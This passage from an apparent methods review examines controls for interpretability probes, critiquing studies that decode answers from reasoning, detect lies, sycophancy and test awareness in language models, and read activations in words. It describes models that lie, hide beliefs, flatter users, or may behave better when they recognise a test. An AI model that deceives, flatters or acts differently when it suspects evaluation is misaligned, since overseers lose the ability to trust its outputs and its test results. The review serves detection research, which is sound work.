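For both kinds of control, control accuracy can be at most $c + (1-c)\,g$, where $c$ is the fraction of test examples whose unit also appears in the training data and $g$ is the accuracy of guessing. When the units are words in ordinary text, $c$ is close to 1, so a probe with enough capacity can approach perfect accuracy. If the researcher instead shuffles labels across independent examples, $c$ is zero and the maximum is $g$.

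Shuffled labels are still useful for finding mistakes. If a probe scores well above chance on them, it must have had improper access to the test labels. For example, the researcher may have tested it on its own training data or left the label among the inputs. But shuffling won't reveal a shortcut that works only with the real labels, because it breaks the shortcut's link to the labels. This is why He and colleagues' shuffled-label control didn't reveal that their probe could succeed on an untrained network.

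### Decoding DeepSeek-R1's answer from its unfinished reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) investigated whether reasoning models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reveals it. They gave DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a widely used 57-subject test. They trained probes to predict which letter, A to D, the model would eventually choose, using only its activations up to some point in the reasoning.

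A linear probe predicts the letter from the activations at a single token. An attention probe uses all the tokens so far. In its simplest form, it computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W\sum_t a_t h_t + b\Big), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(q^{\top}h_t)}{\sum_s \exp(q^{\top}h_s)}$$

where $h_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$. Besides $W$ and $b$, the probe learns a vector $q$, which it uses to score each token, and a softmax turns the scores into the weights $a_t$. The probe then averages the activation vectors using these weights and applies a linear classifier to the average. If $q$ gives high scores to the few tokens that carry information about the answer, the average will consist mostly of those, wherever in the text they are.

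Boppana and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on the beginnings of the model's reasoning, cut at random lengths, and tested the probes on 528 held-out questions. For each question, they computed accuracy over all positions in the text, then averaged across questions. The table shows the best layer for each probe.

| Probe | Labels | Layer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | DeepSeek-R1's final answers | 32 | 87.98 |
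| Linear | DeepSeek-R1's final answers | 32 | 31.85 |
| Attention | Random | 25 | 28.24 |

They put chance at 28%, presumably because the four letters are not equally common. They infer from the last row that the attention probe reads out information already in the activations and does no extra computation.

This does not follow. Boppana and colleagues don't say how they assigned the random labels or divided them between training and test questions. They may have drawn one letter per question or a new one for each beginning, and may have scored the probe against random letters or the model's real answers. But if they held out the same test questions as in the main experiment, the expected score is chance in every case.

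The control can't show whether a probe reads the answer from the activations or computes it. A second copy of DeepSeek-R1, used in place of the attention probe, could reconstruct the question from the activations and work out the answer from scratch. It would do well on the real labels, using an enormous amount of extra computation, and would still score at chance on the random ones.

The attention probe may also have memorised its random training labels. DeepSeek-R1's activation vectors have 7,168 entries, and the training set had at most 4,752 of the 5,280 questions. With one averaged vector per question, the probe's linear classifier could therefore have fitted any assignment of letters.

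Other results better support the conclusion. The same kind of probe, trained on the same questions, failed on DeepSeek-R1's early layers and began to succeed at about layer 20. If the probe had been deriving answers from the wording of the questions, it should have succeeded on the early layers too, where words are usually at least as easy to recognise. Boppana and colleagues also cut the reasoning short and made the model choose a letter immediately. On MMLU-Redux, forced answers from early in the reasoning matched the final ones, as the probe's predictions did, so the information was available to the model itself.

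The probe also scored 67.77% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, without any further training. A few thousand easier questions, only some of them about science, could hardly have taught it enough to work out those answers. (The averages on both tests include late positions, where the reasoning may already have named the answer.)

However, the 56-point gap between the linear and the attention probe suggests that probe accuracy depends a good deal on finding the right tokens and combining them. Boppana and colleagues propose that the gap arises because the model doesn't store its answer at every token. If so, the attention probe does some computation that a linear probe can't, though far less than answering the question would require.

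### Two controls for position in the chain

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) dealt with a confound that does appear in both training and test data. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks. Each question had two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one for the answer alone. In a procedure called patching, they replaced the activation vector at the last token of the answer-only prompt with one from a token in the reasoning, then let the model continue. They labelled the substituted vector "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of Llama's vectors and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

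A linear probe predicted this label from the vector. Since most vectors were labelled as failed, Mehrafarin and Konstas scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering vector above a randomly chosen failed one. The probes averaged 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen, where guessing gives 0.5. All the vectors from a question went into the same fold, so no probe was trained on any part of a chain it was tested on.

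But earlier positions in a chain recover more often than later ones, so a probe could estimate a vector's position and predict the success rate there. Holding out whole questions doesn't prevent this, because the held-out chains have the same token positions. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built two controls with position as the unit.

In the origin control, every position in a task gets one fixed random label, with the overall success rate preserved. In the within-position control, the real labels at each position are shuffled among the questions in the same fold, so the position keeps its success rate but it becomes random which questions recover. Here is an invented example with four questions and four positions, where R stands for recovering and F for failed:

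| Position | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R R R F | F F F F | R F R R |
| 2 | R F R F | R R R R | F R R F |
| 3 | F R F R | R R R R | R R F F |
| 4 | F F F R | F F F F | F R F F |

A probe that could identify the position perfectly, but nothing else, could at best rank the vectors by the success rate of their position, which gives an AUROC of 0.69 on the real labels. It would get the same score on the within-position control, because the success rates are the same, so its selectivity would be zero. On the origin control it would score 1, for a selectivity of −0.31.

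The origin control therefore measures whether a probe can recognise positions and memorise a label for each, as a control task does for words. The within-position control measures how much of the real score the probe could get from position alone. These are the average results, in AUROC:

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control | Selectivity, origin | Selectivity, within-position |
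|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

Position evidently explains little of the average score, but its effect varies by task. On multistep arithmetic, Llama's probe scored 0.879 on the real labels and 0.699 on the within-position control, so position could account for about half of its lead over guessing. On a task that involves tracking three objects as people swap them, Qwen's probe scored 0.802 on the real labels, 0.711 on the origin control and only 0.532 on the within-position control. The probe could recognise positions fairly well, but this would have helped it little with the real labels. A researcher who had only the origin control would see a selectivity of 0.091 and might wrongly suspect that the probe relied on position.

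Mehrafarin and Konstas report that within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, but the result for Qwen on causal judgement means very little. The probe scored 0.524 on the real labels, barely above chance. Its selectivity was 0.042 only because the control probe happened to score below chance, at 0.482.

Within-position selectivity could also have other explanations. Shuffling labels between questions breaks any link between label and question, so the probe's advantage might come from recognising easy questions, where recovery is more common throughout the chain. Shuffling labels within each question would test this, because it preserves each question's success rate. The probe might also respond to particular tokens, such as numbers, in which case the control would need to account for word type.

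The two controls also differ when a probe trained on one task is tested on another. Real probes transferred with an average AUROC of 0.663 for Llama and 0.630 for Qwen, compared with 0.518 and 0.507 for the within-position control probes. Mehrafarin and Konstas left out the origin control here because its random label for position 10 in one task is unrelated to its label for position 10 in another. Memorised labels therefore don't transfer, and any probe would score at chance.

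### Choosing the unit

Which unit to give random labels depends on how the data are split. A researcher can begin by listing the units that occur in both the training and the test set, such as words, positions, templates or whole questions. A probe can apply a memorised label to the test set only if the label belongs to one of these units. Giving fixed random labels to units that never occur in both sets creates a shuffled-label control rather than a control task.

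This happened in *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images. They trained linear probes on 2,048 activations to predict the correct letter for 191 multiple-choice questions. For the control, they gave each question a fixed random letter, citing Hewitt and Liang, and took the selectivity of more than 25 points as evidence that probe capacity couldn't explain the result. But they used five-fold cross-validation, apparently with one example per question, so memorising letters couldn't help on the test questions. A linear probe on 2,048 activations can fit any assignment of letters to 191 questions, but when the letters are random, its expected accuracy on new questions is still 25%.

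The control's label frequencies also didn't match those of the real task. Zhang and colleagues drew the four letters with equal probability, but A was the correct answer to 71 of the 191 real questions. A probe that always answered A would score 37% on the real task and about 25% on the control, so it would have a selectivity of 12 points without using any information from the activations. Their main probes scored between 48.7% and 69.1%, which is still above 37%, the fairer baseline.

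Once the researcher has found a unit that recurs, she can randomise its labels in either of the ways Mehrafarin and Konstas used. Giving each unit a fixed random label shows whether the probe can recognise the units and memorise their labels. Shuffling the real labels within each unit shows how much of the real score the unit's own label frequencies could explain. This shuffling changes nothing if every unit has only one real label, which is nearly true of Li and Subramani's lexemes, since "walked" belongs to "walk" wherever it appears. In that case, the researcher has to hold out whole units, so that the probe is tested on words it wasn't trained on.

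Shuffling labels across all examples is still a useful check for mistakes. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed language models for properties that affect how people assign blame, such as whether someone in a story acted intentionally. They permuted the training labels, kept the real test labels, and accurately described the control as a test of whether the probe's success depends on the link between labels and activations. Researchers who use this control should average over several shuffles, because real classes often form clusters in the activations, and a chance imbalance in the training labels can push predictions for a whole cluster towards the right or the wrong answer.

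Yu and colleagues dealt with memorisation mainly through how they split the data into training and test sets. They built some of their stories from templates with eight types of setting, such as a company or a laboratory, and tested each probe on a type absent from its training data. They also trained a classifier on short strings of letters from the stories, without any activations, to see how much the wording alone revealed. In the three largest of the five models, the probes beat this classifier at most layers.

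Their other stories came from Reddit posts, which they divided into ten folds at random. Each story could have two questions about the same person, one on responsibility and one on blame. Unless both questions always went into the same fold, a probe could recognise a story from its training data and repeat the label. Giving each story a single random label would reveal this, but shuffling labels across questions wouldn't, because the labels of the two questions would then match only by chance.

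## Probes for truth and for awareness of being tested

Safety researchers want to detect a language model's lies from its activations because they can't always trust its answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued on its Alignment Science Blog in 2026 that a reliable lie detector would make it harder for a model to hide things, though it wouldn't make the model aligned. Researchers also want to know whether a model can recognise a test, because the results are misleading if it behaves better in safety tests than in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

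Control tasks are of limited help with such probes because they measure how much a probe can memorise, and a probe that memorises very little can still respond to the wrong property. In the 1,000 sentences where every true sentence mentions a city, renaming the label from "true" to "mentions a city" changes neither the real score nor the control score, so selectivity is the same under both names, as is mutual information.

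### Truth probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including animals, companies and chemical elements. For most topics, they took facts from a table and made false statements by substituting a value from another row, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They ran the statements through OPT and Llama 2 models with about 7 billion weights each, then trained an MLP probe with three hidden layers on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2.

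Probe capacity alone can't explain the result. The probe had more than a million weights and at most about 5,500 training statements, so it could have memorised a great deal, but memorising facts about elements wouldn't help it classify statements about companies. The same classifier trained on BERT's activations was also only 54% accurate.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, built similar probes for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the statements were true, so guessing would be about 50 per cent accurate. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the range over three layers.

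| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83 | 37–41 | 53–60 |
| Companies | 72–77 | 43–56 | 57–63 |

For the last column, the training data also included the original versions of the test statements and negated statements from the other topic. Even then, the probes did only slightly better than chance.

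A probe that handled "not" correctly would score about 82% on the negated facts, and one unaffected by it would score about 18%, because every correct answer would become wrong. The actual scores are in between. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not more generally. One candidate is how often the words in a statement occur together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" often occur together, whether or not the sentence contains "doesn't", while "hydrogen" and "34" don't. Azaria and Mitchell had themselves noted that the probability a model gives to a sentence is related to whether the sentence is true.

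Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took up this criticism by testing whether probes trained on one set of simple statements worked on others. They also introduced a simpler probe, called a mass-mean or difference-of-means probe. If $\mu^+$ is the average activation vector for true statements and $\mu^-$ the average for false ones, the probe's direction and the score it gives to an activation vector $h$ are

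$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad s(h) = v^{\top}h$$

Marks and Tegmark concluded from probing, visualisations and interventions on the activations that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. The 2024 paper *Truth is Universal* addressed the negation problem with a classifier that was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because a statement can mislead without being false. For example, a car seller who is asked about past accidents might truthfully reply that the car has just passed its inspection. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive in this way.

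### Testing lie detectors on new kinds of lie

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, judged probes mainly by how well they worked on data unlike their training data. They studied three behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B: deception, recognising high-stakes situations, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. For each behaviour, they trained five linear probes, some using differences of means and others logistic regression. The table shows the AUROC of the best probe on each dataset, where 0.5 is chance level.

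| Behaviour | Held-out examples from the training set | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 on AI Liar, 0.706 on Roleplaying |
| High stakes | 0.996 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 |

The deception probes show why a perfect score on held-out examples isn't enough. Bajwa and Poesio took 306 true facts and made two prompts from each, one telling the assistant to be honest and the other telling it to be deceptive. Both prompts ended with the same unfinished reply, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probes received activations only from the reply's tokens, so they couldn't simply detect the word "deceptive".

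But in a model like Llama, each token's activations also carry information about the earlier text, so a probe could still detect the instruction from the tokens that follow it. The AI Liar examples wouldn't reveal this, because they too have identical answers and differ only in the situation the prompt describes. In Roleplaying, the situation is the same and the answers differ, so the probe has to distinguish an honest answer from a deceptive one. The drop from 0.992 to 0.706 is what one would expect if the probes mainly detected prompts that call for deception.

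Bajwa and Poesio also point out that the Roleplaying data are less like the training data, but suggest that the model's size may matter too. A similar probe by Apollo Research, on a model with 70 billion weights, scored 0.964 on Roleplaying. Size looks like a weaker explanation for the high-stakes results. Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe scored 0.755 on the new data, while a similar probe on a 70-billion-weight model scored about 0.96. But its developers found that scores rose only from 0.887 at 8 billion weights to 0.916 at 70 billion.

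The sycophancy score has a simpler possible explanation. A sycophantic reply repeats the user's claim, but so does an honest reply when the user is right. Honest agreements made up 29% of the non-sycophantic training examples. A probe that detected only agreement would rank a sycophantic reply above the other 71% and tie with the 29%, which gives it an AUROC of

$$0.71 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.29 \approx 0.86$$

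If the new data had a similar mix, the best probe's score of 0.879 was barely higher. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't check for this shortcut. They could test for it by measuring how well the probes separate sycophantic agreement from honest agreement.

Other tests of transfer have gone worse. *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, a LessWrong post, trained probes on three deception datasets in each of five models. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 tests on a different dataset. Only 11 of the 30 scores were below 0.5, so those 11 must have averaged 0.41 or less. In those 11 tests, the probes tended to rank honest examples as more deceptive than the deceptive ones.

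In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute compared four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But the detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to hide their beliefs, which are closer to the case that worries safety researchers. Anthropic mentions one hypothesis for why earlier detectors failed to generalise: researchers trained them on lies that the models hadn't written, so the detectors may have learned the wrong features.

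### Sixteen pairs of prompts

Heidari and colleagues looked for awareness of testing in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They used 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presented it as ordinary use ("You are talking to a real user:") and the other as a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator:"). Writing $x_i^+$ for the ordinary prompt and $x_i^-$ for the test prompt, they calculated a direction at each layer from the activations at the last token:

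$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big)$$

They then applied this direction to new prompts. Half came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and half from MASK, a test of honesty. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in every model.

Memorisation is a much smaller worry here than with an ordinary probe. Once the pairs are fixed, the formula gives one direction per layer, and no training adjusts thousands of weights to fit the labels. Swapping the labels within pairs could produce only $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ directions, half of which are the opposites of the others. With thousands of activations, even a direction computed by averaging can separate the few examples it came from, but this doesn't help it separate WildChat from MASK. The labels of the test prompts influenced the result only when Heidari and colleagues chose the best layer to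 report.

The direction might therefore track some other difference between the two sets of prompts rather than awareness of testing. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the sets differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the direction probably doesn't reflect these differences, because the prompts in each of the 16 pairs match in all three respects.

Matching the pairs removes those differences from the prompts used to build the direction, but not from the prompts used to test it. For example, the model may represent "evaluator" partly through features it also uses for formal instructions. If MASK contains more formal instructions than people's chats do, the direction would separate the two sets even if the model did not represent which prompts were tests.

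The results for one of the models, a 49-billion-weight version of Nemotron, give a reason to doubt that its direction measures a general awareness of testing. At the last token, the direction worked only in the earliest layers. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the scores over all tokens, the AUROC in the middle layers was about 0.3, so the direction tended to rank real conversations as more test-like than MASK prompts. On two other benchmarks, of mathematics and truthfulness, it had ranked the test prompts as more test-like. They conclude that the separation is real but that its sign depends on the benchmark.

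The direction's scores also correlated only weakly with signs of test awareness in the models' responses. Heidari and colleagues had another language model rate how much awareness of being tested each response showed. The rank correlation between this rating and the direction's score was below 0.19 at every layer of all six models, and in four of them the highest correlation was no higher than for random directions. However, at least 93.9% of each model's responses received the lowest rating, which left little variation for any score to predict.

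### What a random direction can rule out

Heidari and colleagues used random directions as a control for the main result too. These directions had an average AUROC close to 0.5 at every layer in all six models, with little spread. This suggests that WildChat and MASK prompts don't differ so much that almost any direction would separate them.

The average AUROC of random directions is 0.5 for any dataset, because a direction with an AUROC of 0.7 has an opposite with an AUROC of 0.3, and both are equally likely to be drawn. Only the spread around 0.5 shows how well typical random directions separate the data. If the real direction is scored at its best layer, a fair comparison also scores each random direction at its own best layer.

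Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, explains why a random direction can do better than one might expect. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations of the two groups, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations within a group, and $u$ a random direction of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. On average, the squared gap between the groups along $u$ is $|\delta|^2/d$, and the variance within a group is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all the activations. The $d$ cancels. If $g$ is the gap in standard deviations, then

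$$g^2 \approx \frac{|\delta|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\big(g/\sqrt{2}\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ratio of 0.06, for instance, gives an AUROC of 0.57. On the test-awareness data that Noël studied, the formula predicted an average of 0.570 and the measured value was 0.599, counting each direction whichever way round it worked better. Noël offers the formula only as a rough explanation, because it predicts larger differences between models than he found.

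Outperforming random directions shows that a direction is related to some difference between the groups, but not which difference. A direction that tracked prompt length or the presence of multiple-choice options would also pass if the groups differed in that respect.

### How the score depends on the wording

Noël's main experiment varied the wording of the prompts that define the direction. He wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs of framings around identical tasks. He scored each direction on a published set of 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment. The score was the one used in this line of research,

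$$\max_{\ell}\,\big|\mathrm{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5\big|$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether this score rises or falls with model size. Noël found both results across four sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5. The three rows below use the same description of a test, a trial monitored by an oversight team, and differ only in their description of ordinary use. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

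| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Of the 36 pairs of framings, 21 gave positive correlations and 15 gave negative ones. A correlation over four models could easily be noise, so Noël split the test prompts in half and estimated each pair's trend separately on each half. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.78, so the trend depends largely on the wording and not on the particular test prompts. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also gave both positive and negative trends.

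The directions varied with the wording of the framings. Two directions built from the same framings but different tasks were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different framings had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

This makes it hard to compare models. Noël measures reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models:

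$$\text{reliability} = \frac{M}{M + \dfrac{W}{k} + \dfrac{T}{b} + \dfrac{R}{kb}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of wordings and $b$ the number of blocks of test prompts. $M$ is the variance between models, $W$ and $T$ are the variances due to differences between models changing with the wording and with the test prompts, and $R$ is the remaining variance. With one wording and one block, reliability was 0.018. Indefinitely adding test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, but adding wordings would raise it to 0.541. These estimates come from only four models. Reliability in the other families ranged up to 0.263, far below the conventional standard of 0.80.

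This problem threatens Heidari and colleagues' comparisons between models more than their claim that each model has some layer that separates tests from conversations. In one comparison, they found that the AUROC in two Olmo models rose after fine-tuning. They used the same pairs of prompts throughout, but a different wording might favour a different stage of training.

### Comparing a direction with its own noise

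Noël's score uses the best layer and ignores the sign, so even a useless direction scores above zero. With 24 to 36 layers to choose from, at least one is likely to separate the test prompts somewhat by chance. Noël therefore scored directions without the intended content on the same test.

One of his controls randomises the labels. He applied it to directions published by Archit Manek, who had built them from 204 questions, each with two versions that swapped the answer letters. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two versions of question $i$, the control direction is

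$$v(s) = \frac{1}{204}\sum_{i=1}^{204} s_i\,(a_i - b_i)$$

where each $s_i$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. This keeps the prompts and the method but removes the link between the differences and the label. Noël compares it to a control task. However, the random sign belongs to a single pair, not to a unit that recurs in the test data, so the control doesn't measure memorisation. It measures how well an arbitrary direction built from these prompts separates the real test labels.

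Noël's other control draws the direction itself at random. An independent direction at every layer would give the control too many chances to score well, so he made neighbouring layers' directions as similar as in the real data. The similarity still faded too quickly between layers further apart, which raised the control's scores and made it too easy to conclude that a real direction had failed. Of seven models, six scored below the average of this control, but only three scored below the average of the label control. He therefore relies mainly on the label control.

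The averages alone don't show whether a result is surprising, because the scores of one control may vary much more than those of another. Noël divides by the control's own standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{average control score}}{\text{standard deviation of control scores}}$$

A lead of 0.03 is worth one standard deviation if control scores typically vary by 0.03, but three if they vary by 0.01.

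For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the published score was 0.211. Manek's code could format the prompts in two ways and didn't record which one had produced the published results. With the first format, the average control score was 0.148, which gives a $z$ of 2.07. With the second, it was 0.206, which gives a $z$ of 0.18. The published score is therefore fairly good evidence if it came from the first format, but no evidence if it came from the second.

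Across four models and both formats, the control directions averaged between 70% and 116% of the published scores. Three models passed a two-standard-deviation threshold with one format, but none passed with both. Noël concludes that these scores are weak evidence that models can recognise tests, but doesn't conclude that they can't.

### Baselines that see only the text

A text-only baseline is a classifier that predicts the labels from the prompts without using the network. The simplest versions use only word counts or prompt length. If these predict the labels, a probe may succeed just because the activations preserve the words.

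Noël trained a classifier to tell test prompts from ordinary ones by how often each word appeared in his 400 prompts, and its AUROC on held-out prompts was 0.993. Prompt length alone gave 0.595. The test prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the ordinary ones were real user requests, so words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use. Any direction in the activations that responded to the multiple-choice format would score well.

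The word-count baseline shows that this dataset can hardly be used to distinguish awareness of testing from the format of the prompt. It doesn't show that counting words detects tests better than the probes do, because the word-count classifier learned from labelled examples of the same kind as the test prompts, whereas the probes' directions came from other prompts.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, shows why a researcher needs this baseline as well as random labels. He trained a probe on a small Qwen3 model to distinguish 200 reasoning problems, mostly mathematical, from 200 questions of factual recall. In an earlier version of the dataset, length alone had been about 96.5% accurate, so Nabi matched the lengths of the two groups, which reduced this to 65%. These are the results on the matched dataset:

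| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 99.75 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe, random labels | 48.75 | 0.48 |
| Word counts | 96.00 | 0.99 |
| Length | 64.75 | 0.66 |

The probe could be relying on vocabulary even though it scored at chance on random labels, and the word counts show that vocabulary still correlates with the real labels. Nabi accepts this, but argues that the activations carry more information than the words because the probe did slightly better. The activations can't carry more information than the text in Shannon's sense, since the network computed them from it. The probe got about 15 more of the 400 examples right, and a text classifier that also used word order might do as well.

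A low text-only score would be more encouraging, but it would rule out only the cues that the baseline can detect. The baseline should also be given the whole prompt, because the probe's activations come from a network that has processed all of it. In Bajwa and Poesio's training data, the replies are the same in the honest and deceptive versions, so word counts from the replies would do no better than guessing, while word counts from the whole prompt would separate the versions perfectly by the words "honest" and "deceptive".

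## Language models that describe activations in words

A probe predicts only the property that a researcher trained it to predict. Since 2024, researchers have also used language models to answer questions about activations or describe them in words. We call the model that receives the activations the reader, and the model under study, which produces them, the target.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started with a copy of the target. To ask about three activation vectors, they write a prompt with three placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the reader's second layer, they add each vector $v$ at its placeholder:

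$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $h$ is the reader's own activation vector at that position, and the scaling makes the added vector as long as $h$. The reader was trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about the target's instructions, some were yes/no questions about a text, and some required the reader to give the words just before or after the activations.

A reader with 8 billion weights has far more capacity than any probe described so far, and it also starts with knowledge of the world. Suppose the target has processed "United States" and the researcher asks the reader for the country's currency. If the activations only identify the country, the reader can still answer "dollar", whether or not the target had retrieved the currency. Testing on new countries doesn't prevent this, because the reader learned about currencies before it was trained on activations.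 Activations also preserve the input text, so the reader nearly always has something to infer an answer from.

### Giving the reader the text instead

In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether common benchmarks for readers require privileged information. They borrow the term from philosophy and cognitive science, and use it for information about a model that someone can get only by inspecting the model's internal states, not by prompting.

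The benchmark questions were about a country's currency, a dish's country, an athlete's sport and position, a product's maker and a star's constellation. Li and colleagues tested two kinds of reader. Patchscopes inserts a single activation vector into a copy of the model that has had no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the reader on questions and answers, and gives it a layer's activations for the whole text. The baseline was a model with no extra training, which was given the text and the question but no activations. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

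| Reader | Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One activation vector | 38 | 27 |
| LIT | A layer's activations | 64 | 61 |
| Untrained model | Text only | 64 | 68 |

LIT did beat the baseline on some tasks. With Llama, it named the athlete's sport correctly 84% of the time, against 76% for the baseline, an untrained model working from the text. But the grading counted only the first 20 tokens of each answer, which put the untrained model at a disadvantage because its answers were wordier. The baseline shows that a score of 64% on these tasks is no evidence that LIT used the target's knowledge, but it doesn't show that LIT ignored that knowledge.

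Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from layer 15's activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. Average accuracy was again 64%, so recovering the text and answering from it can match LIT's score.

### Facts that only the target knows

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country of origin and five favourites: a food, a drink, a music genre, a sport and a board game. They fine-tuned the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but not the reader. In the original version, the attributes fit the background that each name suggests. In the shuffled version, they redistributed the attributes among the people. In the fantasy version, they made up the attributes as well. These are the results with Llama, in per cent, averaged over the five favourites:

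| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 24 | 25 |
| Shuffled | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the original version, a reader can guess the answer from the name. After shuffling made such guesses unreliable, LIT's accuracy collapsed. Patchscopes kept some of its accuracy, almost all of it on sports and board games. Li and colleagues attribute this to luck, because there are few common sports and games, and Patchscopes produces one answer for each layer of the reader and is scored as correct if any of them is right. When they gave the reader activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it was evidently relying on its own associations with the names.

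The missing facts were at least partly in the activations. On a larger fantasy dataset with up to ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe averaged 25%, against 10% for chance. Both readers scored zero, even though Li and colleagues had first fine-tuned the LIT reader on invented biographies. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which only had to choose from a list, while the readers had to produce a made-up word.

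Karvonen and colleagues had more success extracting secrets from 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Their reader named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. This is good evidence of privileged information, because the prompts didn't contain the word and the reader had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Recovering the text and applying general knowledge therefore wouldn't have been enough.

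A second result is less convincing. The target received an instruction encoded in base64, a standard way of writing data as ordinary characters, and the reader had to report what the instruction required. The reader succeeded 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. But a reader that recovered the encoded text could decode it itself, whether or not the target had done so.

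Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues call this problem "text inversion" in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). To build training questions that resist it, they had a language model split the target model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

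They also tested whether Karvonen and colleagues' reader could explain why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The reader scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activations and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. With 50 tokens, it did better than Qwen3-8B did with the full text and the same question. So a reader can beat a text-only baseline, although this baseline had no special training. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on the same questions with text in place of activations, like the one Li and colleagues used in part of their reconstruction experiment.

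### From activation to text and back

Question-answering readers need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this need in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two models together. The verbalizer turns an activation vector $h$ into a description a few short paragraphs long, and the reconstructor is trained to reproduce $h$ from that description alone. The paper measures success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is $R^2$ for whole vectors. FVE is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation vector.

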